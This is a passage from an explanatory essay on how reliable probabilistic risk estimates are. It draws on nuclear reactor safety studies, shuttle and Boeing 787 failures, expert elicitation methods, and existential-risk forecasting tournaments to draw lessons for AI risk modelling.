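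The government's own experts found little wrong with Rasmussen's study. In *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, L. Manning Muntzing told him on behalf of the regulatory staff that they were in "substantial agreement" with his conclusions about risk, although they thought he was optimistic about some consequences. When the final version of the study appeared, the commission called it an "objective and meaningful estimate".

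### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear matters, had misgivings about the study, especially its executive summary. So in 1977 the commission appointed seven reviewers, including critics and defenders of the study, with the physicist Harold Lewis as chairman. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the error bounds on the probabilities were "greatly understated". The reviewers could not tell whether the probabilities themselves were too high or too low. Lewis later said in *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he had no reason to think Rasmussen had understated the risk, but was sure he had understated the uncertainty.

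The difference matters a lot to an official. With an uncertainty factor of five, 1 in 20,000 could mean anything from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. Lewis and colleagues thought five was too small but declined to name a replacement. If the right factor were 50, the range would run from 1 in 400 to 1 in a million, and a country with a hundred reactors could expect a meltdown anywhere from every four years to every 10,000 years.

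One of their examples concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction when the operators or an automatic system insert them into the core. Rasmussen's team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. A single rod fails about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail one time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures come with failure of the rest, all three fail one time in a million. The team had no good way to choose between these figures, so it took their geometric mean:

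$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

The team's method of averaging gave a probability of one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in two million, which is 500 times as high. The team had no evidence for preferring one kind of average to the other, and the reviewers wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind."

The reviewers got a better estimate from a real fault, not from a better formula. During a test at a German reactor of American design, the emergency system that inserts the rods failed. From this one failure in 659 reactor-years, the reviewers estimated that such a system would fail about 6 out of every 100,000 times a reactor needed it, four to five times as often as Rasmussen's team had calculated. That correction is much smaller than a factor of 500.

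The reviewers found other errors that biased the estimate in opposite directions. The team had probably underestimated common-cause failures, which would make its estimate too low. But it made little allowance for workers improvising in an emergency, as operators did during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which would make the estimate too high. It had also studied only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others, many of which lacked an automatic pump shut-off that reduced one kind of meltdown risk tenfold in the calculations. Lewis and colleagues could hardly follow any calculation in the report from start to finish, and they thought this had severely hampered earlier attempts to check it.

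One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, went further than the rest and doubted that anyone could show that a system as complicated as a reactor had a chance of meltdown far below the limit already known from experience. The few hundred reactor-years on record were enough to rule out a meltdown every fifty reactor-years, but not one every thousand. Only the calculation supported the claim that meltdowns were rarer still, at one every 20,000 reactor-years.

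The power industry's consultants agreed that the estimates were overconfident but disagreed about the direction of the error. In its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on earlier critiques for the industry's research institute, Science Applications, Inc. judged the error bars too small by a factor of 13 and the average risk probably 12 times too high.

### Withdrawal, and an accident

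On 18 January 1979, the commission accepted the review. The commission's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement in which the commissioners withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said they did not regard the study's figure for overall risk as reliable. They continued to support the method. Staff who took the criticisms into account could still use the estimates to compare designs or requirements, but not as the "principal basis" of any regulatory decision.

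The commissioners also told staff to send out the study only with the review and the new statement attached. An official who passes on an AI risk estimate could easily attach the best criticism of it.

Ten weeks later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor slowly lost cooling water, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although the containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as important contributors to the risk, while regulators were concentrating on large, sudden pipe breaks. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and rules still did not reflect this finding.

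The accident vindicated the team's ranking of dangers, but it is much harder to say whether it discredited their overall probability of a meltdown. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years by then. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2.5% at the calculated rate of 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, and about 12% at 1 in 4,000, the pessimistic end of the team's range. The country has since added some 4,500 reactor-years without another meltdown. One meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is four times the calculated rate, but there was a 22% chance of at least one even if the calculation was exactly right. A single meltdown would also be unsurprising if the true rate were 1 in 2,000. And engineers changed the reactors after 1979, partly because of the accident, so the later years are not a fair test of a calculation from 1975.

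### How the numbers entered regulation

After Three Mile Island, official inquiries called for more risk assessment. By 1982, according to Wellock, the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and deciding what to inspect. Wellock thinks the method improved once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest technology.

In 1986, the commission set two safety goals for reactors. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from other causes. In Rasmussen's tables, an American had a 1 in 1,600 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal is about 1 in 1.6 million a year.

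These safety goals are policy, and a plant does not break the law by missing one. Regulators also use a benchmark for the reactor itself, less than one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. This benchmark is a proxy for harm to people, much as a capability threshold is in AI, but nuclear engineers have a model that connects core damage to that harm. The safety goals also give a figure for acceptable risk, which the European Code and the American AI bills do not.

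In 1995, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission told its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, as far as the methods and data allowed, alongside the older safety rules. Suppose a plant's owner wants to test a pump every three months instead of every month. Under guidance from 1998, the owner must show that the change would add very little to the calculated risk of core damage, and must also keep several independent layers of protection, preserve adequate safety margins and monitor what happens afterwards. A safety margin can help even in an accident that the risk assessment left out. The commission calls its approach "risk-informed" regulation, as opposed to "risk-based" regulation, in which the calculated risk alone would determine the decision.

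*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five used fixed guarantees against unacceptable events and probabilities for the remaining risks.

Regulators also took peer review more seriously. In 1989, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a draft successor to WASH-1400, covering five plants, and commissioned a review of its methods and conclusions. From 2002, engineering societies issued standards that list what a plant's risk assessment must contain, so that an independent team can check it against each requirement. For earthquakes, where data are especially scarce, the industry developed formal methods for questioning experts.

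The disputes continued in 2000, when the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that plant studies left out damage from ageing, assumed that reactor vessels could not fail and assumed far fewer worker mistakes than operating experience showed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety defended the method, but acknowledged that the critic had to work from summaries because he had no access to the full assessments. Twenty-five years after WASH-1400, a technically competent outsider still could not audit the numbers, and the committee urged the commission to make public access easier.

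### A shuttle every day for 300 years

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report, compared NASA estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. Feynman restated the managers' figure in terms that people can doubt without understanding rockets: NASA could launch a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one.

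Feynman also looked for the source of the numbers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought mature rockets might achieve a failure rate of 1 in 50, or below 1 in 100 with special care. NASA officials replied that the earlier rockets were unmanned and that, because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance *was* close to 1 or that it *ought* to be.

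If failure were that rare, near misses should have been rare too. Yet on several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the booster rockets' rubber seals, the part that failed on Challenger. Because those flights returned safely, managers believed the seals were sturdy. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that Feynman compared this reasoning to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

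NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights. The managers' estimate implied about a one-in-a-million chance of losing two or more, while the engineers' implied 39%. The case is weaker evidence against *calculated* probabilities than people sometimes suppose, because the managers' number did not come from anything like a fault tree. NASA had relied mainly on engineering judgment for crewed flights, and it turned to probabilistic risk assessment after the Challenger accident.

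### The Boeing 787 battery

To have the 787 certified, Boeing calculated that the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another gave off smoke during a flight in Japan. The whole fleet had then flown for fewer than 100,000 hours, so the failure rate was at least 200 times what Boeing had calculated.

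The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Boston fire, reported in 2014 that Boeing had not allowed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside one battery cell. The heat could spread to neighbouring cells until the whole battery failed. Neither the engineers who reviewed Boeing's assessment nor the Federal Aviation Administration had noticed the omission. Better data on how often a single cell fails would not have corrected the estimate, because the model left out the spread of heat between cells.

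Anyone can roughly check a calculated failure rate against the record by multiplying the rate by the number of flights, hours or years so far, which gives the expected number of failures. For the 787, the expected number was at most 0.01, but there were two failures. The last column below shows the result of one further step, which assumes that failures are unrelated.

| Case | Stated rate | Record | Chance of at least that many failures if the rate was right |
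|---|---|---|---|
| US core melts | 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 1 in roughly 5,000 | 22% |
| Shuttle, engineers | Roughly 1 in 100 flights | 2 in 135 | 39% |
| Shuttle, managers | 1 in 100,000 flights | 2 in 135 | About 1 in a million |
| 787 battery smoke | Less than 1 in 10 million hours | 2 in fewer than 100,000 | Less than 1 in 20,000 |

A short record can show that a risk estimate is far too low, but not that it is accurate. The shuttle's 135 flights, for example, fit a loss rate of 1 in 50 about as well as 1 in 100.

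### What AI risk modellers can borrow

Nuclear and aerospace engineers could improve their estimates because they knew what their machines were made of and roughly how each part could fail. They also had records of near misses, such as the German control-rod test, which let them correct an estimate without a disaster. Regulators helped because they could demand documents, inspect the machinery and stop it from running. After the second battery failure on the 787, they grounded the plane until Boeing had redesigned the battery and its enclosure, which took about three months.

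AI lacks the first of these almost entirely. Jackson and colleagues write that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor or an aircraft fails, whereas general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where nobody can do this. Touzet and colleagues add that developers have no complete blueprint of how their models work, because training produces the internal structure. Misuse adds a further difficulty because criminals, unlike equipment faults, may seek out the weaknesses that would do the most damage.

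Near misses are easier to obtain, since companies and governments can record failed attacks and misbehaving systems. But reactors stay in service for decades, while a record from one AI model may be of little use in judging its successor a few months later. Touzet and colleagues list the lack of outside access among the reasons for uncertainty about AI. That access depends mostly on law, so governments could require it without any scientific advance.

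AI risk modellers know this history and cite it in their favour. Jackson and colleagues say they draw particular inspiration from WASH-1400, and the modellers at SaferAI present their cyber estimates as a similar first attempt, which they expect others to criticise and improve. They argue that even Rasmussen's flawed numbers were useful. To do the calculation, people had to write down assumptions they had previously kept in their heads, so critics could attack each one separately. The calculation also prepared the way for explicit safety goals and drew attention to small leaks and human error before Three Mile Island.

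This is a good argument for building such models and publishing them in full. Lewis and colleagues could expose the control-rod calculation only because Rasmussen's team had written it down. But it supports the models' ranking of dangers much more than their estimate of total risk, and the commission made the same distinction in 1979. AI modellers can't assume their rankings will hold up as well, because Rasmussen's was based largely on failure records for pumps, valves and operators, while most of the cyber rankings depend on a language model's answers.

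The commission could also doubt its total without leaving reactors unprotected, because they already had containment buildings, backup cooling and rules that did not depend on the 1 in 20,000 figure. Touzet and colleagues think AI needs fixed guarantees of this kind for the worst outcomes. They call for research into systems that developers can prove are safe, because the opacity of current models makes strong guarantees difficult. Until such guarantees exist, an error in an AI risk estimate could do more damage than the errors in WASH-1400 did.

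## How good are experts at turning judgment into probabilities?

Nuclear engineers could check an expert's guess about a pump against records of how often pumps fail. AI risk modellers have few such records, so their estimates depend heavily on how well specialists can express their knowledge and uncertainty as probabilities. Most people do this badly, and expertise helps less than one might hope.

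Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa tested how well people turn judgment into probabilities in the 1960s by asking them for ranges that had a 50% chance of containing the right answer. Half the answers should have fallen outside the ranges, but two thirds did, according to a post on a statistics blog, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025). Alpert and Raiffa added that telling everyone to widen their ranges would not be enough, because the errors varied so much between people and between questions.

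Physicists have the same trouble with the margins of error they publish for carefully measured constants of nature. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (2012, a reprint of a 1986 study), Henrion and Fischhoff compared old margins with later, better values and found that many of the margins had been too small. Different laboratories could also agree on a wrong value. Measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 clustered around a value 17 kilometres per second below the one accepted today, perhaps because people stop looking for mistakes once their result matches everyone else's.

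The largest collection of evidence on working experts comes from the mathematician Roger Cooke. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers 530 experts who answered questions from their own fields in 49 professional studies. About three-quarters failed an accuracy test that a perfectly calibrated expert would fail only one time in twenty.

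Granger Morgan, who works on engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, knows this record and still defends expert elicitation. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), he argues that experts' probabilities can be a valuable addition to other evidence, and that words alone are inadequate for describing uncertainty. But he points out that on some topics nobody has the knowledge to support a prediction. He also rejects elicitation as a cheap alternative to research, and would use it only when the best available research still leaves too little knowledge for a timely decision.

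Either condition may fail for AI risk estimates. A specialist who has investigated a hundred ransomware attacks probably knows something about how criminals would use a better tool, but it is much less clear who has equivalent knowledge about human extinction by 2100. And if a company could watch novices try to write malware with an AI system and learn within a few months whether it helps them, it would be hard to justify asking a panel for an estimate instead.

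### Testing the experts first

Cooke addresses overconfidence by testing experts before relying on their estimates. The analyst mixes the questions under study with others from the same field whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one study of food poisoning, 48 experts had to say how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. Their answers to the test questions determine how much weight each expert gets on the questions that nobody can check.

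In a simplified example, two invented experts, Anna and Ben, each answer ten test questions by giving a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. A well-calibrated expert should miss about once. Anna misses twice and Ben four times. Ben's ranges are typically half as wide as Anna's, so he gets twice her score for informativeness.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Misses in ten questions | 2 | 4 |
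| Chance of at least that many misses if the expert is well calibrated | 26% | 1.3% |
| Informativeness | 1 | 2 |
| Product of the two scores | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| Share of the weight | 91% | 9% |

The second row comes from the binomial formula, assuming a 10% chance of a miss on each question. The informativeness score keeps experts from passing by giving absurdly wide ranges. But it varies much less than the accuracy score, which can differ a thousandfold within one panel, so Ben can't make up for his misses by giving narrow ranges.

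Suppose the analyst then asks for the chance that AI-assisted fraud will cost a country more than $1 billion next year. Anna says 10% and Ben says 40%. A plain average would be 25%, but the weighted average is about 13%. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that the full method sets a minimum accuracy score, below which an expert gets no weight. A minimum of 5% would exclude Ben, so the panel's answer would be Anna's 10%. The full method also asks each expert for a middle value, which exposes people who consistently guess too high or too low.

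With only ten questions, an expert whose "90%" ranges contain the truth just 70% of the time has a 15% chance of missing no more than once, and so of looking well calibrated by luck. To test whether the differences between experts were more than luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members a thousand times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions, compared with the two or three studies expected from luck alone. They also estimate that in about a fifth of the studies, the experts may not have really differed.

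### Does the weighting work?

Testing experts' weights on the same questions used to set them would prove little, and the real target questions rarely get an answer. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with about 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Panels weighted this way scored better than equally weighted ones in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 when Cooke and colleagues extended the exercise.

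These scores multiply accuracy by informativeness. The weighted panels averaged 0.43 on accuracy and the equally weighted panels 0.54, where perfect calibration would average 0.5. The weighted panels still had higher combined scores because their ranges were much narrower. That trade-off suits someone who needs a usable range, but an official who mainly fears an outcome outside the range might prefer a wider one.

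Cooke and colleagues also report that the weighting makes single best guesses "65% closer to the truth". The figure comes from an error ratio of 1.65, which means about 39% less error than a plain average of the experts' best guesses. Most of that reduction comes from combining the experts' whole probability curves, which cuts the error by about 32% even with equal weights. The weighting then cuts the remaining error by about 12%. Even that may overstate the benefit of weighting, since this comparison, unlike the one above, seems to use the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

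How analysts combine experts' ranges matters a good deal, and they often do it wrong. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead leaves substantial probability on both original ranges. In the salmonella question, the average of the experts' middle values was 533 positive samples, while the combined probability curves had middle values close to the true figure of 200.

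Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether the weights worked on new questions. He left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. The weighted panel did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Two other critics, Lin and Cheng, first found a significant advantage for the weighting across 28 studies, but later found no significant difference across 40.

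Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to the weighting. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so they get equal weights and jointly predict 50%. If one of the tails is left out, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. The same happens in reverse if a head is left out, so the procedure always pushes the panel away from the answer it has to predict. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the favourable evaluations.

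The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 test questions. Cooke and colleagues set the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, 560 in all. Only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to 100%. A government that commissioned such a panel might end up relying on one expert, and which expert could depend on which three questions were left out. In another study, Colson and Cooke found that equal weights did better however many questions they used to set the performance-based weights. The evidence favours testing experts and, on average, weighting them by their results, but any particular weighted answer may not be an improvement.

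### Two studies of the same reactors

In the 1980s, the US Geological Survey warned that an earthquake like the one that struck Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might happen elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Reactor owners and regulators needed to know how often strong shaking might occur at each plant. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory studied 69 sites for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the power industry's research institute studied most of them too. Both teams relied on panels of earth scientists, because large earthquakes are rare in the eastern United States and nobody fully understands their causes.

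The two teams ranked the sites in roughly the same order, but their figures for the average yearly risk at a site differed greatly, and Livermore's were consistently higher. The median figures were much closer. A single unusual expert can produce this pattern. If four experts put the yearly chance of severe shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 100, the median is still 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 500.

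Livermore's researchers first traced the gap to technical choices, such as the smallest earthquake each team counted and its formulas for how shaking fades with distance. A panel of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, later pointed out that these choices explained why the answers differed, but not why competent people had chosen such different inputs. In further work, Livermore's researchers found that the cause was how the teams had questioned their experts. Once they allowed for this, the gap shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors.

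By then, the regulator, the Department of Energy and the industry had appointed a committee to settle the matter. It chose to write rules for future studies instead of looking for errors in the old ones. In its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), the committee concluded that such studies had disagreed mainly because they followed different procedures, although it thought nobody had fully explained the gap between these two.

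Their rules start with the experts' role. A scientist who has spent twenty years on a theory will naturally defend it, but as a panel member has to judge rival theories too. For a study of Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the organisers chose people who were willing to stop acting as advocates. They also wrote down beforehand the grounds for removing someone from the panel, which included clinging to a single model.

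The committee also wanted everyone to have the same data and to argue face to face before giving probabilities. Many apparent disagreements turn out to be different readings of the question. After one of the committee's workshops, a participant remarked that it was "astonishing how much everyone now agrees". The organisers should then show the experts what their answers imply, so that they can correct any answer with implications they didn't intend. One person or small team should be responsible for the final result. Earlier studies had spread responsibility so widely that some experts felt the results had little to do with them.

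The panel's job is to describe the range of views that informed specialists hold and how much support each deserves. Its members do not have to agree about the science, and this task turned out to be easier than reaching agreement. At the workshops, experts who disagreed about which single model of ground motion was best gave very similar weights when they had to divide their confidence among all the models.

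The same idea helps with outliers. Budnitz and colleagues describe an expert who was certain that earthquakes of the most destructive grade could strike throughout the northwestern United States. On a panel of five, equal weights would give this view a fifth of the total. If the expert admits that not one in a hundred colleagues would agree, a weight of one in a hundred represents the field better. The committee reduces the weight only of experts who cannot support their position with data or reasoning. This safeguard is important because an outlier can be right, as a physicist with the correct value for the speed of light would have been in 1941, when most colleagues would have dismissed it.

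Budnitz and colleagues prefer to weight experts equally when the discussion has gone well, while Cooke would weight them by their test scores. There is less evidence that the earthquake rules produce accurate answers than there is for Cooke's method. The rules make it more likely that two panels will give similar answers, but checking whether those answers are right would take 10,000 years.

AI risk models are just as vulnerable to the problem that divided the earthquake studies. One expert's answers can largely determine an average, and a reader who sees only the average can't tell whether this has happened.

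### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the largest experiment so far on how experts judge existential risks. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists took part, with rewards for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

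Months of argument barely changed either group's views. The earthquake committee had found that discussion removed a lot of accidental disagreement, so this lasting gap suggests that the two groups see the world differently.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what happened.

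| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Rapid progress in language models explains all four outcomes, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than four. Together they favour the experts by much less than the 65 to 1 we would get by treating them as unrelated and multiplying. The superforecasters still did badly, and the experts did not do well either, since they gave these outcomes an average probability of about 25%.

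Neither group was pessimistic about technology in general. Both expected green hydrogen to be cheaper in 2024 than it was. The experts expected a price of $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules were hard to beat because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy enough to move a typical participant to roughly the 84th percentile, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The people who did best on these questions held no distinctive view about the long-term risks, so the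 scores can't settle the dispute over extinction.

More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Superforecasters sometimes give higher risk estimates than experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, their median estimate of the chance of a major AI harm event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

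### A capability that had already arrived

The institute's 2025 study of AI and biological risk shows that a conditional forecast can mislead when experts expect its condition to be met later than it is. The institute asked experts in biology and biosecurity for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most of the experts did not expect this until after 2030, but researchers who ran the test found that a model available in the spring of 2025 had already reached that level.

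A health minister who read only the 0.3% would have relied on a figure whose main assumption was already out of date when it appeared. By the experts' own reasoning, the better figure was 1.5%. Their mistake about the date doesn't show whether 1.5% was too high or too low, because knowing what AI can do is a different skill from knowing what would-be attackers will do with it. But an outsider can check whether a forecast's condition has been met much more easily than they can check the forecast itself.

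### What was the question, and who answered it?

Small changes in wording can move an answer by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could completely take over every occupation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 69-year gap makes it hard to believe that the researchers had a settled view on either.

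About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part, and that low response rate could easily bias the results. Suppose that 30% of a field is very worried about AI and that worried people are three times as likely to answer a survey. They would make up 56% of the replies, so the median answer would come from a worried researcher even though most of the field is not very worried. If people who dismiss the subject are more likely to respond, the bias runs the other way.

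Cooke and colleagues advise against sending questionnaires to a long list of experts and hoping that enough of them reply, at least for measuring uncertainty. A small panel with careful interviews avoids some of the problems with surveys, but the choice of members can matter more than anything they learn from each other. In one later exercise, the organisers recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The median of such a panel depends almost entirely on how many people the organisers invite from each side.

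Panels also miss the views of experts who decline to join. Most of the cybersecurity specialists whom Murray and colleagues approached for their ransomware model did not take part, and nobody knows what they would have estimated.

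## Can a forecasting record vouch for an estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe?

An official who cannot check an estimate can still ask whether the forecaster has been right before. People choose surgeons and weather forecasts this way, and it usually works. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster cannot justify an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI to a sceptic by appealing to past cases, a theory or personal judgment. They think a good record on other questions cannot justify it either, even though the sceptic would then only have to trust the forecaster.

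### Past cases, theories and hunches

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers form the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Someone always has to choose this class, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that a different choice might change a car accident estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. None of these involved a superintelligent machine, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone will build one or lose control of it.

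A good theory can make up for missing cases. Scientists have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI researchers have nothing comparable. Some have estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming it must match the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't cover whether people could control such an AI.

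That leaves forecasters with only their judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

This argument is strong for extinction but weaker for smaller harms. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a reference class can fit more or less well, and there are plenty of past cases of ransomware and fraud to start from.

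### How to score a probability

Analysts usually grade forecasts with one of two formulas. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gave, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2$$

$$\text{logarithmic score} = y \ln p + (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)$$

A lower Brier score is better. The logarithmic score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Both are *proper* scoring rules, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying 30%, and 0.25 from saying 10% or 50%.

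The two rules treat rare events very differently:

| Forecast | Brier, no event | Brier, event | Logarithmic, no event | Logarithmic, event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 0 | 1.00 | Almost 0 | −13.8 |

If the event happens, the Brier score is nearly the same for both forecasts, while the logarithmic score penalizes the lower one severely. If it doesn't happen, which is nearly always the case, both forecasts score almost perfectly under either rule.

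An average score can also hide skill at predicting rare events. In an example from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), half the questions concern events with a 50% chance and half concern events with a 5% chance, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but has no idea about the 50% events averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no idea about the rare events but is fairly good at predicting the 50% events gets a better average, about 0.1.

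Calibration can mislead too. Suppose 100 cardinals enter a conclave, and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives each a 1% chance of becoming pope. One does, so the forecaster's calibration is perfect. A better-informed forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the others 0.5%, and one of the favourites wins. One in five of the cardinals given a 10% chance won, so this forecaster's calibration looks worse, although the forecast was far more useful. The Brier score, where lower is better, is rightly better for the informed forecaster, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the ignorant one.

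### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no scoring rule adequately penalises people who exaggerate rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probabilities of events, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One reports every probability exactly, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for the exact forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule. They conclude that such exaggeration is "simply empirically undetectable".

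The number of forecasts needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\, s}{d}\right)^2$$

where *d* is the exact forecaster's average advantage per question, *s* is the standard deviation of the gap between the two scores on one question (how much luck moves it), and 1.645 comes from the 95%. Under the logarithmic score, the exact forecaster gains about 0.0025 per question on events below 1%. Only one question in a hundred concerns such an event, so *d* is 0.000025.

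In the thought experiment, the two forecasters answer *different* questions, so luck affects each score separately. Then *s* is about 0.7 and *n* is about 2 billion. That is even more than Narayanan and Kapoor found, because they worked only with orders of magnitude and dropped the constants.

But *n* is this large mostly because the forecasters answered different questions, so a gap in their scores may only mean that one set was harder. If both answer the same questions, they give identical answers to 99 in every 100, and the luck on those cancels out. Then *s* falls to about 0.005 and *n* to about 110,000. If every shared question concerns an event with a probability below 1%, *d* is 0.0025, *s* is about 0.05, and *n* is about 1,100.

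| Questions | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different for each forecaster, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same for both, probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same for both, all probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is only approximate, because about five in every thousand such events would happen and a single one can change the result. Still, an insurer could collect a thousand rare events fairly easily. Exaggeration can therefore be detected in principle, and the Brier score's huge disadvantage disappears once both forecasters answer the same questions.

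### When nothing happens

An outsider can detect gross exaggeration sooner, and without a scoring rule. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens. If 1% was right, the chance of that result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rival who gave each event a one-in-a-million chance would have been almost certain that none would happen, so the evidence favours the rival by about 20 to 1. The evidence would be much weaker if the events shared a cause.

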